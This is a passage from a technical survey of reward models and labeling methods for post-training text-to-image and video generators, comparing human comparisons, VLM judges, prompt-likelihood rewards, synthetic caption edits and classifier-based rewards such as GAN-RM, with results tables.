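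The dataset has 23,378 pairs and 94,572 criteria, and its images come from 14 generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Seedream 4.0. Qian and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM first to write suitable criteria and then to compare images by them. They tested its overall preferences on four datasets that weren't in its training data.

| Reward model | Training pairs | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
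|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | About 1.5 million | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| DyCoRM | Under 23,378 | 67.2% | 73.4% | 85.1% | 77.2% |

DyCoRM matches HPSv3 with less than a sixtieth as many pairs, even though HPSv3 trained on data from all four sources. If the figures are right, this is a large saving, although each pair needed several people and about four criteria. The criteria don't seem to explain much of the saving. DyCoRM reached 79.1% on overall preference on the researchers' own benchmark of 822 pairs, and 78.5% without the stage that teaches it to write criteria. High agreement among annotators, varied generators and seeing both pictures at once may matter more.

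However, these figures may be unreliable. Qian and colleagues list a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.65, but an accuracy of 67.2% on a choice between two pictures should give about 0.34. In their benchmark's single-criterion test, 14 of the 16 comparison models are exactly 1.3 points less accurate when the second picture is better than when the first is, and exactly 7.6 points less accurate on ties. Separate measurements of 14 models would almost never produce such identical gaps.

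A separate human test gives DyCoRM some support. Five experts ranked pictures that four reward models had selected from the output of eight open generators, and preferred DyCoRM's selections to those of HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward. The test covered only 100 prompts, so another group would need to repeat the accuracy tests before developers could count on matching HPSv3 with so few pairs.

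## Labels and scores taken from other models

A developer who needs labels for a new generator's pictures can get them from other models and pay for computing instead of annotators. Existing reward models can rank the pictures, general vision-language models can compare them, or software can build pairs in which one picture should be better. Many of these methods still rely on choices that people made years earlier. Those that use no human choices mostly measure how well a picture matches its prompt, not how good it looks.

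### Old reward models as labelers

Karthik and colleagues built an early example, Syn-Pic, in 2024. They took the 58,000 prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2 and made one picture per prompt with each of four generators: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. Five models then scored every picture: ImageReward, PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and VQAScore. The whole dataset cost about $200, compared with an estimated $47,950 for Pick-a-Pic v2's labels.

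The five models score on different scales, so Karthik and colleagues counted wins instead of averaging scores. They compared each picture with three others using each model's scores, which makes 15 comparisons per picture. They then ranked the pictures by win share, φ. A picture that wins 12 of its 15 comparisons has a φ of 0.8.

Their training method, RankDPO, applies the DPO loss to all six pairs in a group of four and weights each pair by

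weight = |2^φ(i) − 2^φ(j)| × |1/log(1 + rank of i) − 1/log(1 + rank of j)|.

If four pictures have win shares of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the best and worst pictures count as a pair about 28 times as much as the third and fourth. A mistake about two similar, mediocre pictures therefore does little harm.

The table shows SDXL's results on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long prompts, after training on different labels. Both scores come from other models. The version in the last row was trained with RankDPO, and the other trained versions with ordinary DPO.

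| Training data | Prompt match | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 0.72 |
| Syn-Pic pictures, random labels | 75.7 | 0.74 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2, human labels | 76.7 | 0.74 |
| Syn-Pic pictures, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.0 | 0.83 |
| Syn-Pic pictures, labels from all five scorers | 78.8 | 0.81 |
| Syn-Pic pictures, all five scorers, RankDPO | 79.3 | 0.81 |

The synthetic labels beat the human ones here, but the pictures were also different, as Pick-a-Pic's are older and smaller. In another experiment, where all the pictures came from SDXL itself, RankDPO still raised prompt match to 78.4, but visual quality reached only 0.74. Much of the visual gain therefore probably came from imitating better generators, which doesn't help a developer whose generator is already the best available.

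Four of the five scorers were trained on human comparisons, from datasets that hold about 2.4 million of them in total. The fifth, VQAScore, uses the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. The $200 is therefore mostly the price of reusing existing human labels.

Karthik and colleagues argue that cheap relabeling keeps preference data from going out of date. Relabeling lets a developer add new pictures, but the labels still come from old scorers. On HPDv3, ImageReward, MPS, PickScore and the original HPSv2 agree with people only 59% to 66% of the time. If five scorers were each right 65% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 76% of the time. But PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 are all built on CLIP, and all four scorers trained on human judgments learned mainly from older pictures, so the scorers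 probably share many mistakes that voting can't correct.

### VLMs as annotators

A general VLM can replace human annotators. *PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to label posters, which need correct lettering and a good layout as well as an attractive picture. Designs make up only 9.9% of HPDv3, so existing reward models have been trained on few of them.

One dataset of poster pairs started with about 1.8 million posters from Seedream 3.0, Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image-Lightning, and used cheap filters to find promising pairs. HPSv3 first scored the film posters. A small version of Gemini then ranked them six times, and a pair was kept only if its order was the same in at least five rankings. For other posters from Qwen-Image-Lightning, two vision models picked out pairs that looked clearly different.

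About 308,000 pairs remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V each compared every pair twice, once in each order, and about 70,000 pairs passed this check. The comparisons produced roughly 1.8 million verdicts, far more than most human datasets contain.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write an analysis of each poster and then score it. For the poster tests, they kept only pairs where at least three of four professional annotators agreed.

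| Model | Posters from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Posters from Seedream and Qwen-Image | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 66.7% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| HPSv3 | 72.9% | 41.2% | 76.9% |
| PosterReward | 86.7% | 86.0% | 77.8% |

HPSv3 does worse than guessing on the newer posters, so it seems to give high scores to something the annotators marked down, perhaps attractive artwork with garbled lettering. PosterReward does equally well on generators absent from its training data, though HPSv3's results suggest that those posters are easier to judge. On ordinary pictures from HPDv3, PosterReward is about as accurate as the version of HPSv3 with the same backbone, which scored 77.6%. However, HPSv3 was used to help choose the film posters, so the human labels it was trained on influenced the dataset indirectly.

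### Written reasons for human labels

RationalRewards, from Wang and colleagues, keeps the human label and takes only the explanation from another model. Qwen3-VL-32B takes a prompt, two pictures and the human choice, and explains the choice in terms of prompt match, visual quality and any text in the picture. It then predicts the human choice using its explanation but not the label. About 72% of explanations pass this check. The explanations include a winner for each aspect, so the model can often get the answer directly from them, and the check therefore probably catches only the clearest failures.

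The data start from 80,000 existing human comparisons, 30,000 of them for editing. The large model next scores each picture separately from 1 to 4, using the explanation as a hint. An 8-billion-parameter model then learns to produce the explanations and scores from the prompt and pictures alone.

The human labels mattered more than the large model's judgments. On the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, the small model scored 59.4% before training and 64.2% after training with human labels, about the same as the large model's 64.1%. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the large model's judgments instead, it scored 57.4%. On the editing pairs in GenAI-Bench, the small model trained with human labels scored 80.1%, compared with 76.3% for the large model.

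It also gave better rewards for reinforcement learning than the general 32-billion-parameter VLM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its steadier scores; a general VLM may score two similar pictures quite differently. A developer can also use the explanations without any training, by revising the prompt based on them and generating the picture again. On several benchmarks, this worked as well as reinforcement learning.

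### General VLMs and trained reward models

Recent general VLMs are usually more accurate than older reward models, but a small model trained for one task can match them on that task. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the source of the table's third row, tested whether models notice objects in the wrong positions. SpatialScore is the reward model trained in that paper.

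| Test | Older reward model | General VLM | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image | HPSv3, 60.2% | Gemini 3 Pro, 74.4% | RationalRewards, 64.2% |
| Posters from Seedream and Qwen-Image | HPSv3, 41.2% | GPT-5, 82.9% | PosterReward, 86.0% |
| Spatial relations | HPSv3, 65.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95.1% | SpatialScore, 95.8% |

The top two models, both specialized, had an advantage because their test pictures came from the same generators as their training pictures. SpatialScore leads by about three pairs out of 365. The general VLMs in the table all date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

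Cost is the main argument for training a small model. Tang and colleagues rejected commercial vision-language models as rewards because reinforcement learning requires too many queries. The open Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached only 76.4% on their test.

### Picture order and added pictures

A VLM judge's choice can also depend on the order of the pictures. In Lai and colleagues' test on the newer posters, Qwen3-VL-Plus was right 98.7% of the time when the better poster came first and 14.2% of the time when it came second, so it usually chose whichever poster came first. Order affected GPT-5 less, with 89.8% and 75.9%.

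*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) describes another weakness. Qwen3-VL-32B was shown three pictures, A, B and C, and chose A. The researchers then added a fourth picture, which belonged to a different prompt and which the same model rated 1.1 out of 10 when scoring it alone. The model switched its choice to B. A change could be reasonable if the new picture were the best, but a bad picture provides no evidence about whether A is better than B.

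One experiment tested whether a judge's top choice changes when a worse picture is added. It used the three pictures that people had ranked highest for each of several hundred HPDv2 prompts, plus a fourth that the judge considered worse than the two leading pictures. When up to 50 different fourth pictures were tried one at a time, the winner varied in 34% to 46% of the sets, depending on the judge, compared with 9% to 18% for 50 nearly identical copies of a single bad picture. The difference was 22 to 31 percentage points for each of five open judges.

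A single bad picture changes the winner less often than these figures may suggest. One added picture had about the same effect as a plain gray square, and it took many tries to find pictures that changed the judge's choice. But reinforcement learning involves many tries, because each run judges thousands of groups of rollouts. In groups of eight rollouts, replacing one losing rollout with another changed the judge's choice among the other seven 17.6 percentage points more often than using near-identical copies did.

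Swap-Pair, the proposed fix, shows the judge only two pictures at a time. It presents each pair in both orders and adds up the log-odds, which measure how strongly the judge favors one picture. Suppose a judge favors A over B by 0.5 but adds 1.0 to whichever picture comes first. A's log-odds are 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when B does, so B would win if the pair were shown only in that second order. Adding the two values cancels the bonus for coming first and leaves 1.0 in A's favor.

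Pairwise results can still form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding a picture could then change which one has the most wins. Swap-Pair therefore removes any picture if another beats it and also beats everything it beats. It repeats this until no such picture is left, then chooses the remaining picture with the most wins. Chang and colleagues prove that adding a picture the rule would remove can't change the winner, as long as the pairwise results stay the same.

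The table compares ways of asking Qwen3-VL-8B to choose the best of several pictures. The last two columns show how much of the largest possible improvement over a random choice each method achieves, measured first by HPSv2.1 score and then by human ratings on a separate benchmark.

| Method | Messages for eight pictures | Choice changes after reordering | Gain in HPSv2.1 score | Gain in human rating |
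|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each picture alone | 8 | 0% | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| Show all together | 1 | 62.5% | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Show all together, average eight orders | 8 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Compare each pair in one order | 28 | 48.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0% | 64.2% | 38.0% |

For reinforcement learning, each rollout's reward is its number of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Chang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with these rewards and used HPSv2.1 to compare its pictures with the original generator's. The trained model's win rate was 11.4 points higher than when the rewards came from showing all the pictures together, and 10.2 points higher than when they came from separate ratings. HPSv2.1 is an old reward model with its own domain gap, but people also preferred the pictures from the Swap-Pair version.

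The method is expensive because it takes *N*(*N* − 1) messages for *N* pictures. With 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, as in the FLUX.2-dev training described earlier, one update would take about 26,500 messages, compared with 1,152 for rating each picture separately.

### Using the likelihood of the prompt

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, get a score from a VLM without asking for its opinion. They measure how easily the VLM could have written the prompt as a description of the picture:

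1. The generator makes a picture from the prompt.
2. A VLM with fixed weights receives the picture and the request "Describe this image in detail."
3. Software supplies the original prompt as the answer and reads off the probability the VLM gave to each token.
4. The reward is the average logarithm of those probabilities.

reward = (1/n) × Σ log p(token t | picture, request, earlier tokens)

Suppose the prompt is "two red boats", with one token per word. For a correct picture, the VLM might give the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for a reward of −0.34. If the picture shows only one boat, the probability of "two" might fall to 0.1, which lowers the reward to −0.88. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the same mistake would lower the reward by only about 0.005. Training compares pictures made from the same prompt, so small differences still count, but other small changes could easily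 hide the effect of a missing boat.

Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B describe about 100,000 pictures and used the descriptions as prompts to train the generator Z-Image. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the trained model with the original model on 2,000 similar prompts. The researchers also tested the trained model on GenEval, which uses different prompts.

| Reward | Wins against the original | Losses | GenEval |
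|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, asked for a score | 28.0% | 31.3% | 0.76 |
| PromptEcho with Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6% | 39.3% | 0.77 |
| PromptEcho with Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.5% | 34.7% | 0.82 |

Scoring images with the same VLM barely helped, because it often gave every image generated from a prompt the same score, which leaves training with nothing to learn from. PromptEcho gives each image a slightly different score. It also improved Qwen-Image-2512, which won 53.3% of comparisons and lost 37.0%.

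Gemini was instructed to ignore visual appeal, so these results don't show whether the pictures became less attractive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not work for things the VLM is bad at judging, such as fine points of photography or small errors in lettering.

*Read It Back* (July 2026) uses the same average and tests it with two generators and nine VLMs of 4 to 235 billion parameters. *CapRL++* (2026) has a VLM answer multiple-choice questions about the prompt from the picture alone and uses the VLM's accuracy as the reward, much like the checklists of Ban and colleagues.

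### Turning the picture back into text

Another way to check whether a picture matches its prompt is to caption it and compare the caption with the prompt. In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) made 12 pictures for each prompt with four generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a fast version of FLUX. A vision-language model captioned each picture, and a text model measured how similar the caption was to the prompt. In each comparison, they labelled the picture with the more similar caption as preferred. This produced 468,000 text-to-image comparisons without human choices.

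They then trained a reward model on these comparisons, using the same BLIP backbone as ImageReward. The table shows how often the original similarity scores and the trained model each matched people's judgments.

| Method | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic v2 | ImageReward data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of caption and prompt | 60.5% | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Reward model trained on those labels | 68.3% | 66.2% | 60.2% |

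The reward model is more accurate than the labels it learned from, probably because many of the captioning mistakes are random and cancel out in training. It is still much less accurate than reward models trained on human labels, such as HPSv2, which scores 83.3% on HPDv2. A caption can list what a picture contains, but two pictures with identical captions may differ greatly in quality.

### Captions with one fact changed

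*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that builds preference pairs from existing captions. A script changes a detail in a caption, for example "three green apples" to "two green apples", and the original is always the preferred version. The script can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

The backbone, Qwen3-VL, stays fixed and processes the image and caption together. A linear head then computes a score from the average of the caption tokens' hidden states at one intermediate layer. The head is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and has only 2,048 weights in the smallest version. Li and colleagues chose the layer using a labeled benchmark, so human labels still played a small part.

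It matters that the two items in a training pair differ in only one detail. When Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions, it scored 36% on a benchmark, worse than guessing, because the two kinds of caption also differ in style and length. Reward models for images can fail in the same way if they learn to recognize generators.

With a 32-billion-parameter backbone, the head scored 72.4%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, on VL-RewardBench, which tests judgments of written answers about pictures. Choosing between generated pictures was harder. Qwen-Image made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether the chosen picture had the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions.

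| How the picture was chosen | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 76.5% |
| Head trained on altered captions, 2 billion parameters | 70.0% |
| Heads trained on pictures from altered prompts | 79.0% |
| CLIP | 79.5% |
| Head retrained on detector labels, 8 billion parameters | 81.9% |
| Best possible choice | 95.6% |

The head trained on altered captions was 6.5 points worse than a random choice. The best result was a gain of 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3), from a head that Li and colleagues retrained on 3,000 pairs of Qwen-Image's own pictures. The same detector labeled those pairs and graded the test. The gain comes from selecting finished pictures, not from training the generator.

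Retraining on a model's own output also lowered scores on reward benchmarks. A head retrained this way for captions scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while two heads trained on altered captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. However, the retrained head was better than those two at choosing captions without invented objects. Developers should therefore test a reward model on the generator they plan to use it with, even if it does well on a public benchmark.

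### Pictures made from altered prompts

Tang and colleagues create preference pairs by altering the prompt. GPT-5 writes a prompt with several spatial relations, then changes one or more of them, for example by moving a lamp from the left of a sofa to the right. The same generator makes a picture from each version. The first picture is labeled as preferred because only it should match the original prompt. Using one generator for both pictures keeps the reward model from relying on generator identity, as in IsoVRBench's constructed video pairs.

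Generators don't always follow the original prompt, so people reviewed each pair and removed those in which the picture meant to match it didn't. The final dataset has more than 80,000 pairs. At five cents a pair, checking 80,000 would cost $4,000, though checking several positions described in a long prompt probably takes longer than choosing a favorite picture.

Training FLUX.1-dev with SpatialScore raised its spatial score on DPG-Bench from 0.871 to 0.932. Training it with GenEval's object detector as the reward instead lowered the score to 0.742. GenEval uses short prompts with a single relation, and what the generator learned from them didn't carry over to longer prompts.

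*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no reward model. For each captioned picture, a language model writes a wrong caption. A version of DPO then trains the image model to make the picture more likely with the right caption than with the wrong one. The researchers used a million captioned pictures, but tested the method only on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

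Software can also create training pairs for visual quality by altering pictures. *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) starts with 7,459 human comparisons, makes altered copies of each preferred picture, and treats the copies as worse. ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor help select a varied set of copies for DPO. Each human choice yields more training pairs, but the added pairs cover only the kinds of damage the software can produce.

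### Human data and new generators

The methods differ in what a developer has to redo when a new generator appears.

| Source of the label or score | Measures | Human data still involved | What a new generator requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward models | Both prompt match and looks | Millions of older comparisons | New scores, which may inherit the domain gap |
| VLM judges | Both | The VLM's training data, and comparisons behind any reward model used as a filter | New verdicts, plus a human check on a sample |
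| Written reasons for human choices | Both | One choice per pair | New human choices if the old ones no longer transfer |
| Likelihood of the prompt | Prompt match | The VLM's training data | No new labels |
| Similarity of caption and prompt | Prompt match | Training data for the captioning and text models | New pictures and captions |
| Altered captions | Prompt match | Original captions and a labeled benchmark | Possibly new detector labels |
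| Altered prompts | Prompt match | Reviews of the finished pairs | New pairs and reviews |
| Altered pictures | Mostly looks | One choice per original pair | New preferred pictures to alter |

Rewards for prompt match should transfer best, because checking whether an image shows two boats works the same way whichever generator drew it. They don't keep images from looking worse, though, as the lower aesthetic scores in Hong and colleagues' experiment showed. A developer who uses one of these rewards will usually need a second reward for visual quality, and the methods for building that one still depend on human choices or on a VLM's judgment, which people have to check.

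## Learning a reward from a few hundred good examples

A developer can also learn a reward for visual quality from a few hundred pictures of the kind the generator should make, without asking people to compare pictures. The developer trains a classifier to tell these examples from the generator's own output, and a new picture gets a higher reward the more it resembles the examples. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) built a reward model of this kind, GAN-RM, from 500 examples. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM matched or beat training on about a million human comparisons by most automatic scores, but it fell short on the stronger SDXL.

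### A classifier in place of comparisons

GAN-RM is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator trained against a classifier to produce pictures the classifier mistakes for real ones. GAN-RM uses the classifier as a reward model. Its 500 target pictures come from JourneyDB, a public collection of Midjourney images, and its negative examples are 500 pictures from the generator being trained. The two sets don't need to share prompts.

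A frozen CLIP vision network turns each picture into 1,536 numbers. A small network with about 7 million weights then produces ŷ, the estimated probability that the picture belongs to the target set. Training minimizes the average of

loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)],

where y is 1 for a target picture and 0 for a generated one. If ŷ is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a target picture and 2.30 for a generated one.

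Because 500 examples are few, Liu, Zhan and colleagues add pseudo-labels. The trained classifier scores many more generated pictures. Low-scoring ones get the label 0, and the top ones get a label that depends on their rank r:

y = exp(−αr).

With α = 0.1, the picture ranked first gets a label of 0.90, the tenth 0.37 and the fiftieth 0.007. The classifier then trains again on all the data. The benefit was small. When the classifier picked the best of several pictures, pseudo-labels raised the average ImageReward score of its picks from 0.048 to 0.071, while simply averaging several checkpoints of the classifier raised it to 0.067.

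Post-training runs in rounds:

1. The current generator makes new pictures.
2. The classifier trains to tell the same 500 targets from these pictures.
3. The generator makes ten pictures for each prompt, and the classifier's highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair.
4. DPO trains the generator on 20,000 such pairs, and the next round starts from the result.

### Fresh negatives and the domain gap

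With equal numbers of target and generated pictures, a perfect classifier would give

ŷ(x) = p_target(x) / (p_target(x) + p_generator(x)),

where each p measures how common pictures like x are in that set. Suppose dramatic side lighting appears in 10% of the targets and 1% of the generator's pictures, and the two sets are otherwise alike. A picture with this lighting scores 0.10/0.11, or 0.91, so training makes the lighting more common. Once it appears in 10% of the generator's pictures, a retrained classifier gives it 0.5. If it overshoots to 40%, the score drops to 0.2. An ordinary reward model that liked the lighting would go on rewarding it.

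GAN-RM addresses the domain gap by always taking its negative examples from the generator in use, whereas human comparisons cover the generators that existed when people made them. A developer with a new generator only has to make new pictures and retrain a small network. Retraining also updates the reward as the generator changes during post-training, although the reward stays fixed within each round.

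However, the classifier learns to separate pictures from two sources, while post-training uses it to rank ten pictures from one source. It could separate the sources by a trace such as sharpness and still be useless for ranking the ten, like a reward model that has learned to recognize generators. Liu, Zhan and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on human preference comparisons, which would test this directly. Their indirect evidence is encouraging, because among ten pictures for the same prompt, those that GAN-RM ranked higher also scored higher on PickScore, ImageReward and HPS.

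### Results against a million comparisons

The main comparison is with DiffusionDPO, which trains the generator by DPO on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the overall statistics of a set of pictures are from those of a reference set, here JourneyDB. A lower FID means the two sets are closer.

| Generator | Method | FID | ImageReward | PickScore |
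|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DiffusionDPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.87 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GAN-RM, best of ten | 68.51 | 0.072 | 19.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GAN-RM, three rounds of DPO | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.03 |
| SDXL | None | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.24 |
| SDXL | DiffusionDPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.63 |
| SDXL | GAN-RM, best of ten | 62.05 | 0.890 | 21.31 |
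| SDXL | GAN-RM, three rounds of DPO | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.31 |

GAN-RM needed more than one round of training to take the lead on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its ImageReward score was 0.099 after the first round, well below DiffusionDPO's, and rose to 0.223 after the second. Liu, Zhan and colleagues didn't run three rounds with a frozen classifier, so the gain could come from retraining the classifier or just from training the generator longer.

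On SDXL, three rounds of training did no better than picking the best of ten pictures from the unchanged generator. SDXL's pictures were closer to JourneyDB before training, so it probably had less to gain from imitating that dataset.

The savings are large. Pick-a-Pic's labels would cost nearly $50,000 by the earlier estimate, while sampling and training for Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 26 hours on four processors, or about $208 at $2 per processor-hour. If that covers only one round, three rounds would cost about $600. Even 500 examples may be more than necessary, since 50 gave 86% of the improvement in FID that 500 did.

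Fourteen volunteers also preferred the GAN-RM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the untuned original, choosing its pictures 74.4% of the time across 50 prompts. The margin of error is about 12 points if each prompt is counted only once, so the preference is clear. The volunteers didn't compare the GAN-RM version with DiffusionDPO or judge pictures from SDXL.

For video, GAN-RM used 500 stock-footage clips from Artgrid as targets and VideoCrafter2 as the generator. It raised VideoCrafter2's score on the automatic benchmark VBench from 80.44 to 81.38. VideoDPO, which scores clips with a large collection of specialized vision models, reached 81.93.

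### The human choices behind the examples

Training GAN-RM requires no human comparisons between pictures, but its target images still reflect human preferences. Someone judged Midjourney's pictures worth imitating, and Midjourney collects its users' choices, which very likely helped shape those pictures. The method therefore replaces many individual comparisons with a single decision about which collection to imitate.

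The evaluation also depends on human comparisons, because ImageReward, PickScore and HPS were all trained on them. This doesn't contradict the claim about training, and PickScore should, if anything, favor DiffusionDPO, which was trained on the same dataset. FID is a weaker test because it gives better scores to images that resemble JourneyDB, the source of GAN-RM's targets. On SDXL, DiffusionDPO made FID slightly worse but scored best on every other measure.

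Earlier methods relied more explicitly on human choices. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN-Diffusion, which trains a generator against its own earlier version. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, so it needs no separate classifier, but the preferred picture is always a target image and the rejected one comes from the earlier version.

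SPIN-Diffusion used the winning pictures in Pick-a-Pic as its targets, so it doesn't need the rejected pictures, but it still needs people to label which picture won. After three rounds, its average PickScore was 22.00, compared with 21.89 for a version that Yuan and colleagues trained with DiffusionDPO. Its aesthetic score rose more clearly, from 5.89 to 6.25.

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* combines the two stages of self-play into one and uses the 500 Pick-a-Pic pictures that HPSv2 scored highest as targets. In a user study, people preferred the resulting model 75% of the time over the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 57% of the time over a DiffusionDPO version that had first trained on the same 500 pictures.

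Photographs seem to make it possible to build preference pairs without labelling them by hand or relying on other generators. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) started with professional photographs from HPDv3. Software found the most noticeable region of each photograph, and an old generator repainted it. The photograph is the preferred picture and the repainted copy is the rejected one. Human comparisons still influence the data indirectly, because the team kept the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScores, and PickScore is trained on human comparisons.

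They also repeated the procedure with generated pictures as the targets. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Source of the good examples | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 |
| DiffusionDPO, 851,000 human comparisons | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 |
| Professional photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 |
| Pick-a-Pic pictures | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 |
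| Popular generated pictures from the website Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 |

The choice of examples mattered more than the switch from comparisons to photographs. The best set consisted of pictures that many Civitai users had responded to, so it too recorded human preference. The scoring models were trained mainly on generated pictures and may favor them, but HPSv3 was trained partly on HPDv3's photographs and may overrate the photograph version.

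Eighteen people compared pictures for 60 prompts and preferred the photograph-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to both baselines. Increasing the number of pairs from 256 to 512 helped, but further pairs added little. Chen and colleagues write that their method complements human judgment but doesn't replace it.

### Pictures judged without their prompts

GAN-RM's score depends only on the picture, so it can't penalize a picture for missing an object named in the prompt. This did little harm in the main experiment, where CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, rose slightly from 0.698 to 0.710 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

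A second experiment used GAN-RM to make pictures safer, with 15,690 safe pictures as targets instead of 500. The share of inappropriate pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 42% to 18%, but CLIPScore also fell, from 0.698 to 0.591. Some of that drop is intended, because the prompts asked for unsafe content. But a reward that ignores the prompt can't distinguish a safe version of the requested scene from an unrelated safe picture.

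Pictures of the right subjects can partly make up for this. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 by reinforcement learning against a classifier built on DINOv2, a vision network that takes no text. The target images came from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, which made eight for each prompt. The share of text that Stable Diffusion 3 wrote correctly rose from 59% to 69%, and its GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Garbled letters look unlike anything in Qwen-Image's pictures, so a classifier can penalize them without knowing what the prompt asked for.

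Another solution is to include the prompt. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *FAIL* that a classifier with only visual features may not enforce the match between picture and text. They mainly use Qwen3-VL-2B, a small VLM that receives both. SPIN-Diffusion also accounts for the prompt, because the generator's probabilities depend on it.

### Learning a style or learning quality

A classifier can't know which differences between the two sets matter. If the targets are more saturated than the generator's pictures, saturation raises the reward whether or not anyone prefers it. The formula for the perfect classifier makes this precise. Its log-odds are

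log(ŷ / (1 − ŷ)) = log(p_target / p_generator).

Reinforcement learning with β = 1 and the reward r = log(p_target/p_generator) multiplies the generator's probabilities by e^r, or p_target/p_generator, which gives exactly p_target. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the target set, including its most common subjects and its faults, without improving on it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Finn and colleagues with working out the connection between classifiers and rewards in 2016.

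Mao and colleagues produce this effect on purpose. Their method gave Stable Diffusion 3 an anime style when the targets were anime pictures, and a science-fiction look when they were science-fiction pictures. This is useful to a developer who wants a particular style, but it means that a high reward isn't evidence of quality unless the targets differ from the generator's pictures mainly in quality. They report that 200 targets worked as well as 1,000, but they measured this by similarity to the targets, which can't separate style from quality.

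Chen and colleagues pair each photograph with a partly repainted copy. The two pictures have the same subject, layout and lighting outside the repainted region, so they differ mainly in the damage from repainting. Training on these pairs alone raised PickScore only from 20.65 to 20.74. Most of the full method's gain required an earlier stage that pulled the generator toward the photographs as a whole, and that stage can transfer style as well as quality.

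For video, Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, add a third group: clips that don't come from the current generator but are poor in some respect, such as motion. Writing s for the score, their loss is

log(1 + e^(s(generated) − s(good))) + 0.5 × log(1 + e^(s(poor) − s(good))).

The first term trains the model to separate good clips from the generator's clips, as in GAN-RM. The second trains it to rank good clips above poor ones, which it can't do by recognizing the generator. The good and poor clips come from VideoDPO's preference pairs, so the second term brings back the need for labels. Su, Han and colleagues don't report a run without the second term, so we don't know how much it contributes.

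### Retraining the reward during post-training

*FAIL* compares a reward model trained once with one that keeps training, a comparison missing from GAN-RM. The examples are 13,000 pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro, one per prompt, and the generator is FLUX.1-dev.

| Training | Updates | UniGen-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.84 | 8.71 |
| Direct imitation of the examples | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
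| Reward model trained once | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Reward model trained once | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Reward model retrained throughout | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| DPO, each example against a current picture | 400 | 62.83 | 10.73 |

The fixed reward model improved results at first, but later its scores kept rising while the other measures fell, whereas the retrained model kept improving results. Some of the training prompts came from UniGen-Bench's training set, which probably raised all the results on that benchmark, but the comparison between methods is still fair.

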